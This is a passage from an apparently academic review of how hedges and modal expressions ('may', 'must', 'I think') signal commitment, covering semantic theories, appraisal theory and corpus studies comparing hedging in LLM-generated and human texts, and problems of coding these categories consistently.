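The evidence from tense is strong, but the evidence from conditionals is weaker. Rett finds "If it might rain tomorrow, I should bring an umbrella to work" acceptable whether the possibility comes from a forecast or from a layman's guess. The sentence works even if nobody has mentioned rain, so it is hard to explain as an echo. Verstraete's conclusion also covers only auxiliaries. He notes that "is it possible that all human beings are descended from a single woman?" is normal, while the same question with "possibly" is odd. Maché describes a standard explanation, going back to Lyons and the linguist Kees Hengeveld, that adverbs like "possibly"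 are subjective and adjectives like "possible" are objective.

### The case for truth conditions

Formal semanticists explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it would be true. On the standard theory of modals, which Angelika Kratzer developed, these conditions involve possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be. For probability, the relevant worlds are those compatible with what some person or group knows. Rett gives a version in which G is the group and p is the claim:

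- "May p" is true if, for every member of G, p holds in at least one world compatible with what that member knows.
- "Must p" is true if, for every member of G, p holds in all such worlds.

If the group G contains only the speaker, the result is Lyons's subjective reading, and a larger group gives the objective one. This is why linguists can disagree about whether "Sydney may be the capital" is false. The sentence is true if G contains only a badly informed speaker, and false if G includes anyone who knows that Canberra is the capital.

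Anna Papafragou, whose 2006 paper Rett discusses, supports the theory with the sentences "My grandfather is sick", "My grandfather must be sick" and "My grandfather may be sick". If the modals added nothing to the content, all three would be false when the grandfather was healthy. Papafragou thinks most people would call only the first false. Her judgement is convincing for "may", but semanticists dispute it for "must".

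Embedded sentences give further evidence that "might" is part of the proposition. "Sam thinks it might be raining" describes Sam's belief about what is possible given what Sam knows. If "might" only showed the speaker's attitude, it couldn't be part of that belief. Conditionals support the same conclusion. In "If it might be raining, I should take an umbrella", the possibility of rain is part of the condition, because it is a reason to take the umbrella even if no rain falls. "But" works differently. If somebody predicts a disaster "if Jane comes to the party but John doesn't", the contrast signalled by "but" isn't one of the things that would cause the disaster.

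Listeners can also reject the modal judgement. In an example that Rett repeats, one person says that Bill might be in his office and another replies, "Nuh-uh, he can't be. He never works on Fridays." This is even easier with "it's likely that". Someone who replies "it isn't likely, it's only possible" rejects the likelihood but leaves open whether Bill is there.

Papafragou thought that subjective modals nevertheless resist such treatment. If somebody says "This professor must be smart" after meeting her, the reply "That's not true" means that the professor isn't smart, not that the speaker was wrong to infer it. Papafragou explained that subjective modals, like "I conclude that", are tied to the speaker and the moment of speaking.

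Rett doubts this explanation. "It is surprising that Superman must be jealous of Lois" sounds odd, but replacing "must" with "may" makes it acceptable, so the choice of modal seems to matter more than whose judgement it is. The modals also don't always behave like "I conclude", since "Wow, John must have arrived on time!" sounds normal but "Wow, I conclude John arrived on time!" doesn't. She suggests, without a full theory, that acceptability depends on whether the listener can tell what information the judgement rests on. To her, "If it might rain tomorrow, Jeb will stay inside" sounds bad when the prediction comes from twinges in somebody's leg. Chatbot users usually can't tell what information a "may" rests on either.

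Roberts, another semanticist, argues instead that a denial addresses the modal judgement only when somebody's state of knowledge is relevant to the question under discussion. If a user has asked for the capital of Australia, "that's wrong" will normally be about the city. Davidse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their "Really?" test. They count even "I think" and "there's a chance" as the speaker's assessment, as long as the claim that follows is the main point.

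Davidse and her co-authors also argue that Halliday weakened his own case after 1970 by describing probability as a scale from "it is so" to "it isn't so". They object that this scale has no place for "he mustn't have left yet", in which "must" gives a high probability to a claim that is already negative. His earlier account puts the negative inside the claim and the probability outside it, so the sentence fits it easily and a coder has a clearer procedure to follow.

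The dispute remains open. Hacquard and Wellwood (2012), in *Embedding epistemic modals in English*, attribute it partly to disagreement about how freely epistemic modals embed. Willer, in *Dynamics of Epistemic Modality*, denies that sentences with these modals have truth conditions relative to what somebody knows, and proposes a dynamic semantics. Measuring commitment doesn't require settling the dispute, because even on the standard theory "may p" consists of a modal and a claim, and a researcher can check the claim and code the modal separately.

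A researcher must consistently check either the whole sentence or the claim alone. The speaker in the earlier example gets 95 of 100 plain answers right, 75 of 100 with "probably" and 40 of 100 with "may". Checking the claims alone gives 210 correct answers out of 300, or 70 per cent. If the researcher checks the whole sentence only for the "may" answers, and counts them all as true because the speaker really didn't know, the total rises to 270, or 90 per cent, and the speaker gains 20 percentage points just by hedging.

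### Is "must" weaker than a plain statement?

In 1972 the linguist Lauri Karttunen observed that "John must have left" seems to express less commitment than "John has left". Lassiter's *The weakness of must* summarises and defends Kratzer's explanation, which is that "must" covers only the most normal of the worlds that the speaker's knowledge allows. Suppose people come in with wet umbrellas. In the most normal worlds it is raining, so "it must be raining" is true even if the umbrellas are wet only because a film crew is spraying the street. On this account "must p" can be true while p is false.

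von Fintel and Gillies (2010), in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, put "must" above "almost certainly" on a scale of strength and argued that it is not weak at all. They defended the position in *Still going strong* (2021). If a ball is in box A, B or C, and it isn't in A or B, then "it must be in C" expresses no doubt. A speaker whose "must" turns out to be wrong also can't retreat by saying "I only said it must be raining", although "I only said it might be" works well.

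On their account, "must" signals indirect evidence. Somebody watching the rain through a window wouldn't say "it must be raining", but somebody who sees only wet umbrellas could. Let K be the set of things the speaker knows directly, and B the set of worlds in which all of them are true. "Must p" is appropriate only if nothing in K settles p by itself, and it is then true if p is true in every world in B. At the window, K contains "it is raining", so "must" is inappropriate. With the umbrellas, K contains "people have wet umbrellas" and "they have them only if it is raining". Neither settles by itself whether it is raining, but together they imply that it is. Since whatever somebody knows is true, the real world is always in B, so "must p" can't be true when p is false.

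Lassiter replied with examples from the internet. In one, the writer describes an old Ford Mustang whose speedometer shows 38,000 miles and says that "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". von Fintel and Gillies answer that the writer starts to consider more possibilities halfway through the sentence. They find "Although I don't know for sure, it must be 138,000" unacceptable, because "although" makes such a shift harder. Their reviewers disagreed with that judgement, so it is weak evidence.

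Lassiter also ran an experiment about a raffle in which Bill held one of 1,000 tickets. More participants accepted that Bill "must not have won" than that "we know" he hadn't, which suggests that "must" demands less than knowledge. Although 58 per cent agreed with the "must not" sentence and 92 per cent agreed that a win was possible, different people judged the two sentences, so the figures don't show that anybody accepted both. von Fintel and Gillies cite a later experiment in which the same people judged both sentences, and it did not reproduce the result. They explain the gap between "must" and "know" as a difference in tolerance for small exceptions. People will say that the villagers are asleep when one of them is awake, but are less willing to say that all the villagers are asleep.

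Two other proposals connect "must" with the speaker's reasons. Goodhue (2017), in *Must φ is felicitous only if φ is not known*, holds that speakers should use "must" only for what they don't know. The exchange "Do you know if it's raining?" "Yes, it must be" sounds normal, which is awkward for this view. Mandelkern, in *What ‘must’ adds*, argues that "must" requires a salient argument for the claim. The answer "it must be Canberra, because Sydney is too close to the coast" fits this view, although its argument is bad.

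Coders can keep "must" in the high column. But it is unsettled whether a plain statement is stronger than "must", and a numerical scale shouldn't assume Halliday and Matthiessen's view that it is. A switch from "it is Canberra" to "it must be Canberra" may mark the answer as an inference, with no loss of confidence.

### When the hedge is itself a claim

Claims with percentages are easier to defend than claims with "must". von Fintel and Gillies imagine a speaker, Alex, who calls it "99.9% certain" that it is raining and then learns that it isn't. They judge that Alex can properly insist on not having been wrong, strictly speaking. Alex can say this because the claim was about certainty, and it could be correct even if it wasn't raining.

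Such a claim can also be false when the main claim is true. Lyons's example of a community of ninety people, thirty of them unmarried, gives four cases.

| | Alfred is unmarried | Alfred is married |
|---|---|---|
| There's a one-in-three chance that Alfred is unmarried. | Right about the chance, and p is true | Right about the chance, but p is false |
| There's a 70% chance that Alfred is unmarried. | Wrong about the chance, but p is true | Wrong about the chance, and p is false |

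If a coder checked only whether Alfred is unmarried, both answers in a column would get the same mark. The chance in the table is calculated from a known group of people. There is no such group for "there's a 70% chance that Canberra is the capital", so the number can only express how sure the answer is meant to sound, and a coder can treat it as commitment. But a 70% chance of rain usually reports a forecast, so the coder needs to check it against that forecast.

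The word "chance" can belong entirely to the proposition. Davidse and colleagues contrast "there was no chance that she would cry now", which gives somebody's estimate, with a report that a man "had no chance of survival" when his heart stopped, which describes his condition. By the same reasoning, "patients at this stage have a 70% chance of survival" states a statistic without hedging it. The only uncertainty it mentions is about each patient's survival, so if the true figure is 40 per cent, the speaker is confidently wrong.

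"Studies suggest that the drug lowers blood pressure" also contains two claims: that studies exist and point that way, and that the drug works. If nobody has done such studies, the first claim is false even if the drug works. If the studies exist but are misleading, the first is true and the second false. The wording also doesn't settle how far the writer accepts the second claim, since a writer could add "and they are right" or "but they are badly designed".

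In *Modality in Mind*, Nuyts gives a theoretical reason for treating such reports separately. He argues that the traditional notion of modality should "ultimately evaporate", because its members have too little in common. In his scheme, judgements of probability and inferences from evidence are "attitudinal": they express kinds and degrees of speaker commitment. Ability and hearsay are not attitudinal. He groups ability with categories such as time and gives hearsay a separate status. Although he rejects the traditional category, his boundary between probability and ability is close to the one Halliday drew in 1970. His scheme would exclude "studies suggest" from the measure of commitment when the phrase only passes on what others have found.

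### Which of the twelve cells hold up best

The adverbs "certainly", "probably" and "possibly" best support separating commitment from the proposition. They have no tense, they are usually awkward in questions, and removing one leaves a complete claim to check. "Probably" does occur after "if", but when Verstraete's sceptical reader also says "if readers will probably disagree", that reader is again echoing someone else's view.

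"It's certain that", "it's likely that" and "it's possible that" give the weakest support to the idea that grammar keeps commitment outside the proposition. Speakers can put the likelihood in the past, ask about it, make it a condition or deny it, all without settling whether the claim is true. Coders can still use these forms when the claim is the main point of the answer, but if the answer goes on to justify the likelihood itself, with a forecast or a frequency, they have a second claim to check. Halliday and Matthiessen call both the adverbs and these clauses objective, so their division between subjective and objective doesn't predict which forms will cause problems.

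The auxiliaries fall in between. "May" embeds fairly easily, as the umbrella sentence shows with the closely related "might". "Must" embeds less easily but adds a condition about evidence, and the coder can use "will" only after ruling out that it is a forecast.

When "I think" is a metaphor for "probably", it keeps commitment outside the proposition nearly as well as an adverb does. "I'm certain" and "I wouldn't rule out" are riskier because they are easier to take literally, as descriptions of the speaker. Someone who says "I'm certain that Canberra is the capital" while having doubts is right about Canberra but has misdescribed their own state of mind. Checking such a self-description in a model's answer would take evidence about the model as well as its words.

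## What do hedges do besides report doubt?

Halliday's scheme classes "perhaps" as a low-value expression of probability, but speakers also use it when they have no doubt. An editor who has just looked up a date may still tell an author that "perhaps this date is wrong". If models' answers contain the same kind of "perhaps", a coder who records each one as weak commitment will underestimate the commitment some answers express. Linguists who study evaluation and academic writing describe such words by their effect on readers, and several have counted them in model-generated text.

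### Wording that makes room for other views

The systemic linguists J.R. Martin and P.R.R. White set out a theory called appraisal in their 2005 book *The Language of Evaluation*. One part of it, engagement, covers how writers treat views other than their own. It starts by distinguishing single-voiced from many-voiced wording. The University of Reading's *Appraisal Framework* (2018) quotes their definition of single-voiced wording as "no recognition of dialogistic alternatives". "Canberra is the capital" is single-voiced because it contains no sign that anyone might think otherwise.

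Many-voiced wording leaves either more or less room for other views. *The engagement category*, a coding scheme adapted from the 2005 book, lists two moves that expand that room and five that contract it. The examples here are invented.

| Move | Effect | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertain | Expands | Presents the claim as one possibility among others | Canberra is probably the capital. |
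| Attribute | Expands | Assigns the claim to somebody else | My teacher says Canberra is the capital. |
| Deny | Contracts | Raises a contrary view and rejects it | Sydney isn't the capital. |
| Counter | Contracts | Replaces a claim that the reader might expect | Sydney is bigger, but Canberra is the capital. |
| Concur | Contracts | Assumes that the reader agrees | Of course, Canberra is the capital. |
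| Pronounce | Contracts | Insists on the claim | I assure you that Canberra is the capital. |
| Endorse | Contracts | Treats an outside source as reliable | The atlas shows that Canberra is the capital. |

These moves don't correspond to Halliday's values. "Canberra must be the capital" has high value, but Martin and White class this "must" as Entertain, together with "may" and "probably", because all three present the claim as somebody's assessment. A denial such as "Sydney isn't the capital" contracts the room for other views without a modal word, since people mostly say it when somebody might think that Sydney is. A plain statement and one with "I assure you" both sound confident, but only the second implies that the listener might disagree.

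Coders can also use Engagement to classify "studies suggest", which has no obvious modal value. They can code it as Attribute, and "studies show" as Endorse, because "show" commits the writer to the result. But Geng, in a 2015 study quoted in the Reading guide, had trouble separating endorsement from neutral or sceptical reporting in real texts. Martin and White's own examples mostly depend on the reporting verb.

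### Saying "I think" without doubting

White objected in *Beyond modality and hedging* (2003) to the common view that "may" and "I think" show weak belief. He drew on the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who held that everything people say responds to what others have said and anticipates their replies. A writer who expects disagreement has a reason to present even a firmly held view as one among several. When a columnist who has campaigned for years against a new airport writes "I think the airport is a mistake", the columnist is using "I think" to acknowledge that some readers want the airport. Readers who know about the campaign won't conclude that the columnist is undecided.

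White's argument works best for opinions, because two people can disagree about an airport even if neither lacks information. It is weaker for facts that anybody can look up. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "I think it's Canberra", it has no rival group of readers to accommodate, so the obvious reading is that "I think" expresses doubt. But if the user has just said that it's Sydney, "I think" could soften a correction.

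In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) describe a hedge as a sign that a writer is reluctant to be categorical, either because the claim may be untrue or because it may have an unwelcome effect on readers. Boosters such as "clearly" raise the writer's commitment and leave readers less room to disagree. One British student in their collection wrote that it is "probably true to say" that the British are among the most insular people in Europe. The student may have lacked evidence about other countries, wanted to soften an insult to a British examiner, or both. The hedge also leaves the writer with less to take back if the claim turns out to be wrong.

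For a coder, the main difference between the two accounts is how much there is to decide. Someone using Martin and White's categories only has to code "probably" as Entertain, but someone using hedges to measure confidence must also decide whether the word expresses doubt or consideration for the reader.

Hyland also uses the word "engagement", but with a different meaning. *A Corpus-Based Comparison of Interactional Patterns In ELF Student and LLM-Generated Essays* lists the features he means, including addressing readers as "you", asking them questions, giving them instructions and making personal asides. A text could have none of these features and still use "may" and "perhaps" often.

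### Telling doubt from politeness

Suppose a user asks why a diary and a newspaper give different dates for a storm. A model answers, "Perhaps the date in the diary is wrong. People sometimes wrote their entries days later, but the newspaper may also have made a mistake." Another user asks for comments on an essay that says Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1972. The model answers, "Perhaps the date in the essay is wrong. Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927."

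"Perhaps" expresses doubt in the answer about the storm, but in the answer about the essay it is a courtesy, because the next sentence leaves no doubt that the essay is wrong. A coder can see this without knowing any Australian history, because the evidence is an unhedged statement elsewhere in the answer that settles the hedged claim. If the answer had given the year as 1937, that would also have ruled out 1972, and the coder should still classify "perhaps" as polite.

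A coder can also look for a competing explanation, which makes sense only if the matter is open. The answer about the storm includes one. The answer about the essay criticises something the user wrote, and people commonly soften criticism, refusals and advice. Another test is to replace "perhaps the date is wrong" with "I don't know whether the date is wrong". The new wording fits the answer about the storm but contradicts the rest of the answer about the essay.

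Often none of these signs will be decisive. If the comment on the essay had read "Perhaps the date is wrong. You may want to check it", it could have been a tactful correction or a real guess. It would be safest to record low value and leave the function open. Even when the hedge is clearly tactful, the coder should keep the low value for the sentence and note separately that the answer as a whole is firm. Without that note, an average over sentences would make the correction look tentative.

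The "perhaps" in "Perhaps you should change the date" makes the advice less forceful. Counting it as doubt about a fact would be a mistake, because the sentence proposes an action.

### Fewer hedges, and fewer boosters too

Jiang and Hyland compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 generated on the same topics, such as fox hunting, boxing and the lottery. They searched both sets for 140 markers from Hyland's earlier work and checked every match in context. The table gives rates per 1,000 words.

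| | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| References to the writer, such as "I" | 0.08 | 3.20 |

The students hedged nearly three times as often as GPT-4, but they also used over three times as many boosters. GPT-4's essays therefore showed less emphasis as well as less caution, and a larger share of their statements had no marker. Relative to its boosters, GPT-4 hedged slightly more than the students, with 2.4 hedges per booster compared with their 2.2.

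Hyland's list of hedges is wider than Halliday's category of probability. "Would" makes up 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges but only 18 of GPT-4's 543. Many uses of "would" describe a hypothetical case, as in "a ban would cost jobs", and need not express doubt. Without "would", the hedging rates fall to 13.6 for the students and 7.2 for GPT-4. GPT-4's most common hedge was "often", with 125 uses against the students' 49, and Halliday would class that as usuality. A narrower count of "may", "might", "could", "possible", "possibly", "probably", "perhaps", "maybe", "likely" and "unlikely" gives 8.1 for the students and 3.7 for GPT-4. The size of the gap depends on which words are counted, but even on this narrower count the students' rate is more than twice GPT-4's.

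The list of boosters raises a similar problem. Jiang and Hyland include "think" and "believe", but Halliday and Matthiessen treat "I think" as a median expression. The students used these two verbs 142 times, nearly a fifth of their boosters, and GPT-4 used them six times. "Must" was the most common booster in both sets of essays (83 uses by GPT-4 and 84 by the students). In persuasive essays, some of those uses may be demands, such as "the government must act".

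Alghazo, Rabab'ah and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement strategies in human-written and AI-generated academic essays*, applied Martin and White's categories to 40 essays by students and 40 by ChatGPT. The students more often used both moves that expand and moves that contract. They used Entertain more, and they more often denied or countered other arguments. ChatGPT almost never used wording like "of course" to assume the reader's agreement. Alghazo and his colleagues also describe a high proportion of hedging in ChatGPT's essays. Both findings can be true if hedges make up a large share of ChatGPT's smaller number of moves.

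The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because both took their student essays from the Louvain Corpus of Native English Essays, whose writers may be unusual. Jiang and Hyland note that the student essays had far more stance markers than published research articles, while GPT-4's essays had fewer than the articles. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* also compares 145 student essays with 145 by ChatGPT, but for engagement in Hyland's sense, and reports that ChatGPT's essays had fewer engagement features, particularly questions and personal asides.

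A much smaller study, *Interpersonal meaning in AI-human conversations* (Zein, Rosa and colleagues, 2026), coded five casual and five academic answers from ChatGPT, about 80 clauses in all. It found mostly high-value modality and hardly any engagement in the academic answers, and a mixture of values in the casual ones. The two findings about the academic answers are hard to reconcile under Martin and White's definitions, which treat modal expressions as a form of engagement. The coders may have counted some plain statements as high-value modality, which would hide the difference between "it is" and "it must be". Their values also cover both certainty and obligation, so a "high" value could mean strong obligation rather than certainty. With only ten answers and no human writing for comparison, the study can't show whether ChatGPT is unusually assertive.

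### When most of the modality is about actions

A model may use modal expressions mostly to state obligations. *Almost Clinical* uses Halliday's categories to classify 724 modal expressions in 192 synthetic mental-health records from two small models, Llama and Mistral. Of these, 597 stated requirements, as in "It is essential to consider these factors", 71 concerned willingness or ability, and 56 concerned likelihood, a group that here includes words like "sometimes". A count of all modal words in these records would therefore be a poor measure of confidence.

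The rate at which the two models expressed likelihood also varied roughly tenfold with the kind of document. Initial assessments, which describe a patient's condition and history, contained 41 of the 56 expressions, or about 1.8 per 1,000 words. Care plans, letters to patients and doctors, and referrals contained the other 15, or less than 0.2 per 1,000 words. The researchers had no real records for comparison, so the low rates could reflect either the models or the way clinicians write.

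*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people and models use the language of obligation, counting "must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should" in several collections of text. In stories responding to the same 150 prompts, people used these words 25.7 times per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them 9.7 times and GPT-4o 7.6 times. In essays, school students used them 52.9 times per 10,000 words and GPT-4o 25.3 times. In a separate collection of personal advice and moral judgements, the human rates were about 50 per 10,000 words, and the rates for the eleven models ranged from 13.0 to 33.5.

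The shortage didn't affect every word equally. On average across news-based narratives and answers to questions, people used "have to" 5.3 times per 10,000 words and models 1.7 times. But models used "must" 3.4 times against people's 2.5, and "need to" 5.3 times against 4.4. In the school essays the pattern for "need to" reversed, with GPT-4o using it 0.3 times and the students 7.7 times. Hart and colleagues think that models have learned the habits of formal writing, in which "must" is common and "have to" is less so. They say that alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training, may also contribute.

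These figures don't measure obligation cleanly, because a program matched the words without checking their meaning. Hart and his co-authors say that their counts show which modal words writers use and don't assign a meaning to each use. For example, they list "must be a witch" among the expressions of obligation in a human story, although it would normally be a conclusion about somebody. In a study of confidence, that phrase belongs under high-value probability, and most of the rest of the list doesn't belong at all.

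Obligation still affects how readers respond to a hedge. "You should see a doctor" and "you may need to see a doctor" can follow from the same medical judgement, and a writer might choose the milder wording to avoid giving orders. If a model avoids "should", a reader may take its advice as less urgent, but Hart and his co-authors didn't test readers' reactions.

### Genuine and performed hesitancy

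Some phrases sound cautious without specifying any doubt. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to separate these phrases from other markers of certainty and doubt. He compared 75 argumentative texts by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by models. The human texts came from magazines, websites and policy institutes, and all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the model texts from questions Bakhshi derived from the experts' texts.

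He calls a marker "genuine" if it gives a degree of certainty or points to evidence. These include modal verbs, adverbs such as "probably", phrases such as "judging by the biopsy results", and reports such as "we measured". "Performed" markers sound cautious but give no basis for the caution. Some are claims that a subject is complex, with no explanation of why, as in "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". Others refer to a viewpoint or condition without specifying it, as in "from a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible".

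| Average markers per sentence | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Both | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.356 |

The models used performed markers at twice the human rate and genuine markers at a rate between those of the two human groups. With both kinds combined, the models used markers slightly more often than the experts, whereas Jiang and Hyland found that GPT-4 used them less often than students.

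Bakhshi combined these figures with rhetorical devices, such as lists of three parallel phrases, into a score for "form-meaning divergence". If R is the number of devices per sentence, P the number of performed markers and G the number of genuine ones, the score is

D = R × P / (G + 1).

The average score was 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for models. The formula is meant to give high scores to texts that combine elaborate rhetoric with empty caution, and lower scores if they also contain genuine markers. But genuine markers have little effect on the score because of the 1 in the denominator. Doubling P doubles the score, while doubling G from the models' average of 0.242 lowers it by only 16 per cent.

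The same constant distorts his second measure, G / (P + 1). Bakhshi takes a result above 1 to mean that genuine markers outweigh performed ones. Putting the models' averages into the formula gives 0.217, although genuine markers were more than twice as common as performed ones in their texts. The separate densities are easier to interpret than either formula.

Neither formula includes accuracy or internal confidence, so the scores are separate from truth by definition. Bakhshi compares one kind of wording with another, though he calls his subject "miscalibration", and a text full of true statements could get a high score.

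### Does "performed" depend on the facts?

By Bakhshi's definitions, a coder needs only the text to recognise a performed marker. A coder who knows nothing about the brain can classify "the relationship between consciousness and neural activity is deeply nuanced" by checking whether the writer explains the difficulty. That explanation may come in a later sentence. "It depends on how one defines causation" is empty if the writer moves on, but not if the next sentence sets out two definitions and what follows from each. The annotation went sentence by sentence, so it could miss such an explanation.

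A language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi didn't fully check its reliability against human coders. Belem and colleagues found that models' estimates of a speaker's confidence shift with the truth of the statement, so the annotations may depend on truth even if the category definitions don't mention it. A model that recognizes that a question has a settled answer might be more likely to label caution about it as performed.

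The names of the categories also imply more than their definitions establish. "Studies suggest" counts as genuine even if no such studies exist, and "this is a nuanced question" counts as performed even if the writer is deeply unsure. White would also dispute that performed hedges are empty, because a phrase like "from a certain perspective" can show readers who hold another view that the writer knows about it. The label "performed" fits only if the phrase's only purpose is to express doubt.

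One of Bakhshi's interpretations does depend on the facts. He found that 24 per cent of the models' texts ended by leaving the question open, against 2.7 per cent of the experts' and 8 per cent of the non-experts'. He suggests that the models may use phrases like "remains an open question" by reflex, even where the evidence settles the matter. To check that, somebody would have to judge the evidence on each question, not just the wording.

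### Why the counts disagree

The studies differ in so many ways at once that their disagreement can't be traced to a single cause.

| Study | Model text | Compared with | Hedging by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Hyland | GPT-4, persuasive essays | British students | About a third of the students' rate |
| Alghazo and colleagues | ChatGPT, academic essays | Students from the same collection | Fewer moves that expand, as well as fewer that contract |
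| Bakhshi | Four newer models, argumentative texts | Experts and non-experts | Genuine markers between the two groups, performed markers at twice the human rate |

These results can't show whether newer models hedge more than GPT-4 did, because the prompts and the human writers changed too. Bakhshi found no significant differences among his four models on his combined measures, but with only 12 texts from Gemini and 13 from Claude, he could easily have missed one.

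The prompts in the two studies pushed in opposite directions. Jiang and Hyland's prompt on transport told GPT-4 to act as an expert in academic writing and produce 16 essays "with a persuasive writing style", which does little to encourage expressions of doubt. Bakhshi told his models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". He thinks this increased the number of genuine markers and reduced the number of performed ones, so ordinary output might be worse. The uncertainty instruction could also have encouraged phrases such as "there are no easy answers". Running the same prompts without it would show which effect it had.

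The answer also depends on which people the models are compared with. Bakhshi's experts and non-experts differed more from each other in genuine markers than the models differed from either group. Genre doesn't explain everything, because ChatGPT also used fewer hedges than humans in academic book reviews, according to a 2025 study by Yao and Liu that Hart and his co-authors cite. But ChatGPT's reviews contained more markers of the writer's stance and interaction with readers overall, because it used so many expressions of attitude.

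Finally, the studies count different things. Bakhshi's genuine markers include "we measured", which expresses no doubt, and "must", "certainly" and "clearly", which Hyland classes as boosters. His figure for models could therefore rise because they sounded more certain. Jiang and Hyland separate hedges from boosters but include "would" and "often" among the hedges. Neither study reports how many claims had no marker. A writer can halve the rate of hedges per 1,000 words by adding description between the claims, so a comparison of expressed commitment would have to count the claims, including those with no marker, and record how much commitment each expresses.

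## Can people or programs code these categories consistently?

Comparing how much commitment two sets of answers express means little unless a second coder would assign mostly the same codes. The evidence on coder agreement comes mainly from appraisal theory and from counts of certainty words, so it applies only indirectly to Halliday's three values. It shows that coders disagree a lot, often because their instructions don't define where a category ends.

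### Where careful coders disagree

"Visitors may enter by the north gate" gives permission on a sign, but it can state a possibility in a guard's plan for a busy day. "Must" can likewise express a requirement or a conclusion. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) cite counts in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* showing that the more common meaning of each word depends on the kind of text.

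| | "May" expressing possibility | "Must" expressing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| American English, mostly written | 83% | 16% |
| Speech to young children | 44% | 65% |

A coder who always chose the more common meaning in written English would misclassify one "may" in six and every "must" that expresses a conclusion. Small language models can show the same bias. For each meaning of a modal, Başar and her co-authors averaged the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the word inside a model, and checked which average a new example was closer to. They used isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles. With GPT-2, a model from 2019, this method correctly classified 99 per cent of the non-epistemic uses of "must", such as obligations, but only 8 per cent of the conclusions. On a different set of sentences, each with a context that made the meaning clear, it correctly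 classified 97 per cent of both.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for "must" contains no information about the words that follow. RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides, classified 90 per cent of the isolated "must" sentences correctly. Coders should likewise see the whole answer and the user's question, because either may show which meaning is intended.

Negation makes "may" even harder to code. "The drug may not be safe" means that it is possibly unsafe, while "you may not take it with alcohol" means that you are not allowed to. Coders also have to decide which claims a modal expression covers. In "I think Canberra is the capital and parliament moved there in 1927", "I think" could cover both claims or only the one about the capital. Adding "that" before "parliament" would extend it to both. Without such a clue, coders need a rule, and all following the same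 rule matters more than which one they choose.

In reported speech, the certainty may belong to someone other than the writer. "The builders were certain that the bridge would hold" is a firm statement about the builders, but it leaves open what the writer thinks of the bridge. Even trained coders can miss this distinction. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) told students to code only a speaker's own emotions in TED talks, but one student coded an emotion in a sentence about other people who "didn't really like the music".

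Under Halliday's rule, stacked hedges of the same value count as one judgement, but readers don't always combine them the same way. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese readers split over an answer meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some seemed to read the two hedges together as expressing almost no confidence, and others as expressing low to moderate confidence. A coder can still code the answer as low value, but that code won't predict how a particular reader will interpret it.

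Researchers have treated "I think" in at least three ways. Halliday and Matthiessen give it median value, Jiang and Hyland counted "think" as a booster, and a word list discussed below omits it. White's airport example showed that it may express no doubt when the claim is an opinion. Coders could always give it median value and separately record whether the claim is one of fact or opinion. Researchers studying factual confidence could then exclude the opinions.

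### What a word list gets wrong

These ambiguities can change the result of a study. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, examined 85 interviews with four commentators, including the investor Ray Dalio. Chen counted negative words such as "crisis" and "debt", and emphatic words such as "always", "absolutely", "must" and "everyone". Across the 21 months in which Dalio gave interviews, the two counts correlated at 0.851, so he seemed to sound more certain when he was gloomier.

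Chen then had a language model label all 32,625 sentences in the interviews as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. The correlation between Dalio's monthly shares of negative and emphatic sentences was 0.206, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 21 months of data. The word list had flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences as certain. The model labeled 223 of them differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral.

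Chen's examples show what went wrong. The model labelled the sentences containing these four phrases as hedged.

| Phrase | Words on the emphatic list | What the phrase does |
|---|---|---|
| "never absolutely totally confident" | "never", "absolutely" | Denies full confidence |
| "a certain body" | "certain" | Refers to a particular body without specifying it |
| "sort of clear" | "clear" | Describes the speaker's measures of conflict |
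| "almost everything" | "everything" | Limits what the winner of a technology war would win |

Chen is right that counting words misreads all four, but the model's labels don't match Halliday's categories either. "Almost" reduces the size of the claim without reducing commitment to it, since a speaker can be certain that the winner will take almost everything. A coder using Halliday's scheme would give that sentence median value because it begins with "I think", not because it contains "almost". "Sort of clear" describes the measures rather than a degree of probability. The label is justified for the sentence with "a certain body" because it contains "maybe" twice.

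### What was the ground truth?

The comparison has no human labels. Chen uses one model's labels as the reference, so the figure of 223 counts disagreements between the word list and the model, some of which could be the model's mistakes. The instructions listed the labels "emphatic" and "hedged" without defining them, and included a rule to prefer "neutral" if unsure. No one checked the 324 sentences that the word list and the model both treated as certain.

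Chen repeated the labelling with another model, GPT-5.4, on ten samples of 100 sentences, but compared only the resulting correlations. Comparing the models' labels sentence by sentence would have been more informative, because two models can produce the same correlation while labelling different sentences as hedged.

The samples also complicate Chen's conclusion that negative talk attracts hedging. For three of the four speakers, months with more negative sentences also had more hedged ones, with a correlation of 0.875 for the economist Kenneth Rogoff. But in the samples, negativity and hedging were almost uncorrelated from sentence to sentence (about 0.01 for both models). Negative sentences were slightly more likely to be emphatic, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.12. Speakers may hedge more in months when they are more negative without hedging the negative sentences in particular.

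Part of the fall from 0.851 to 0.206 may come from the arithmetic. For a month with N interviews containing L characters in total, Chen's formula converts a raw word count c into the score

f = c × 30,000 × N / L.

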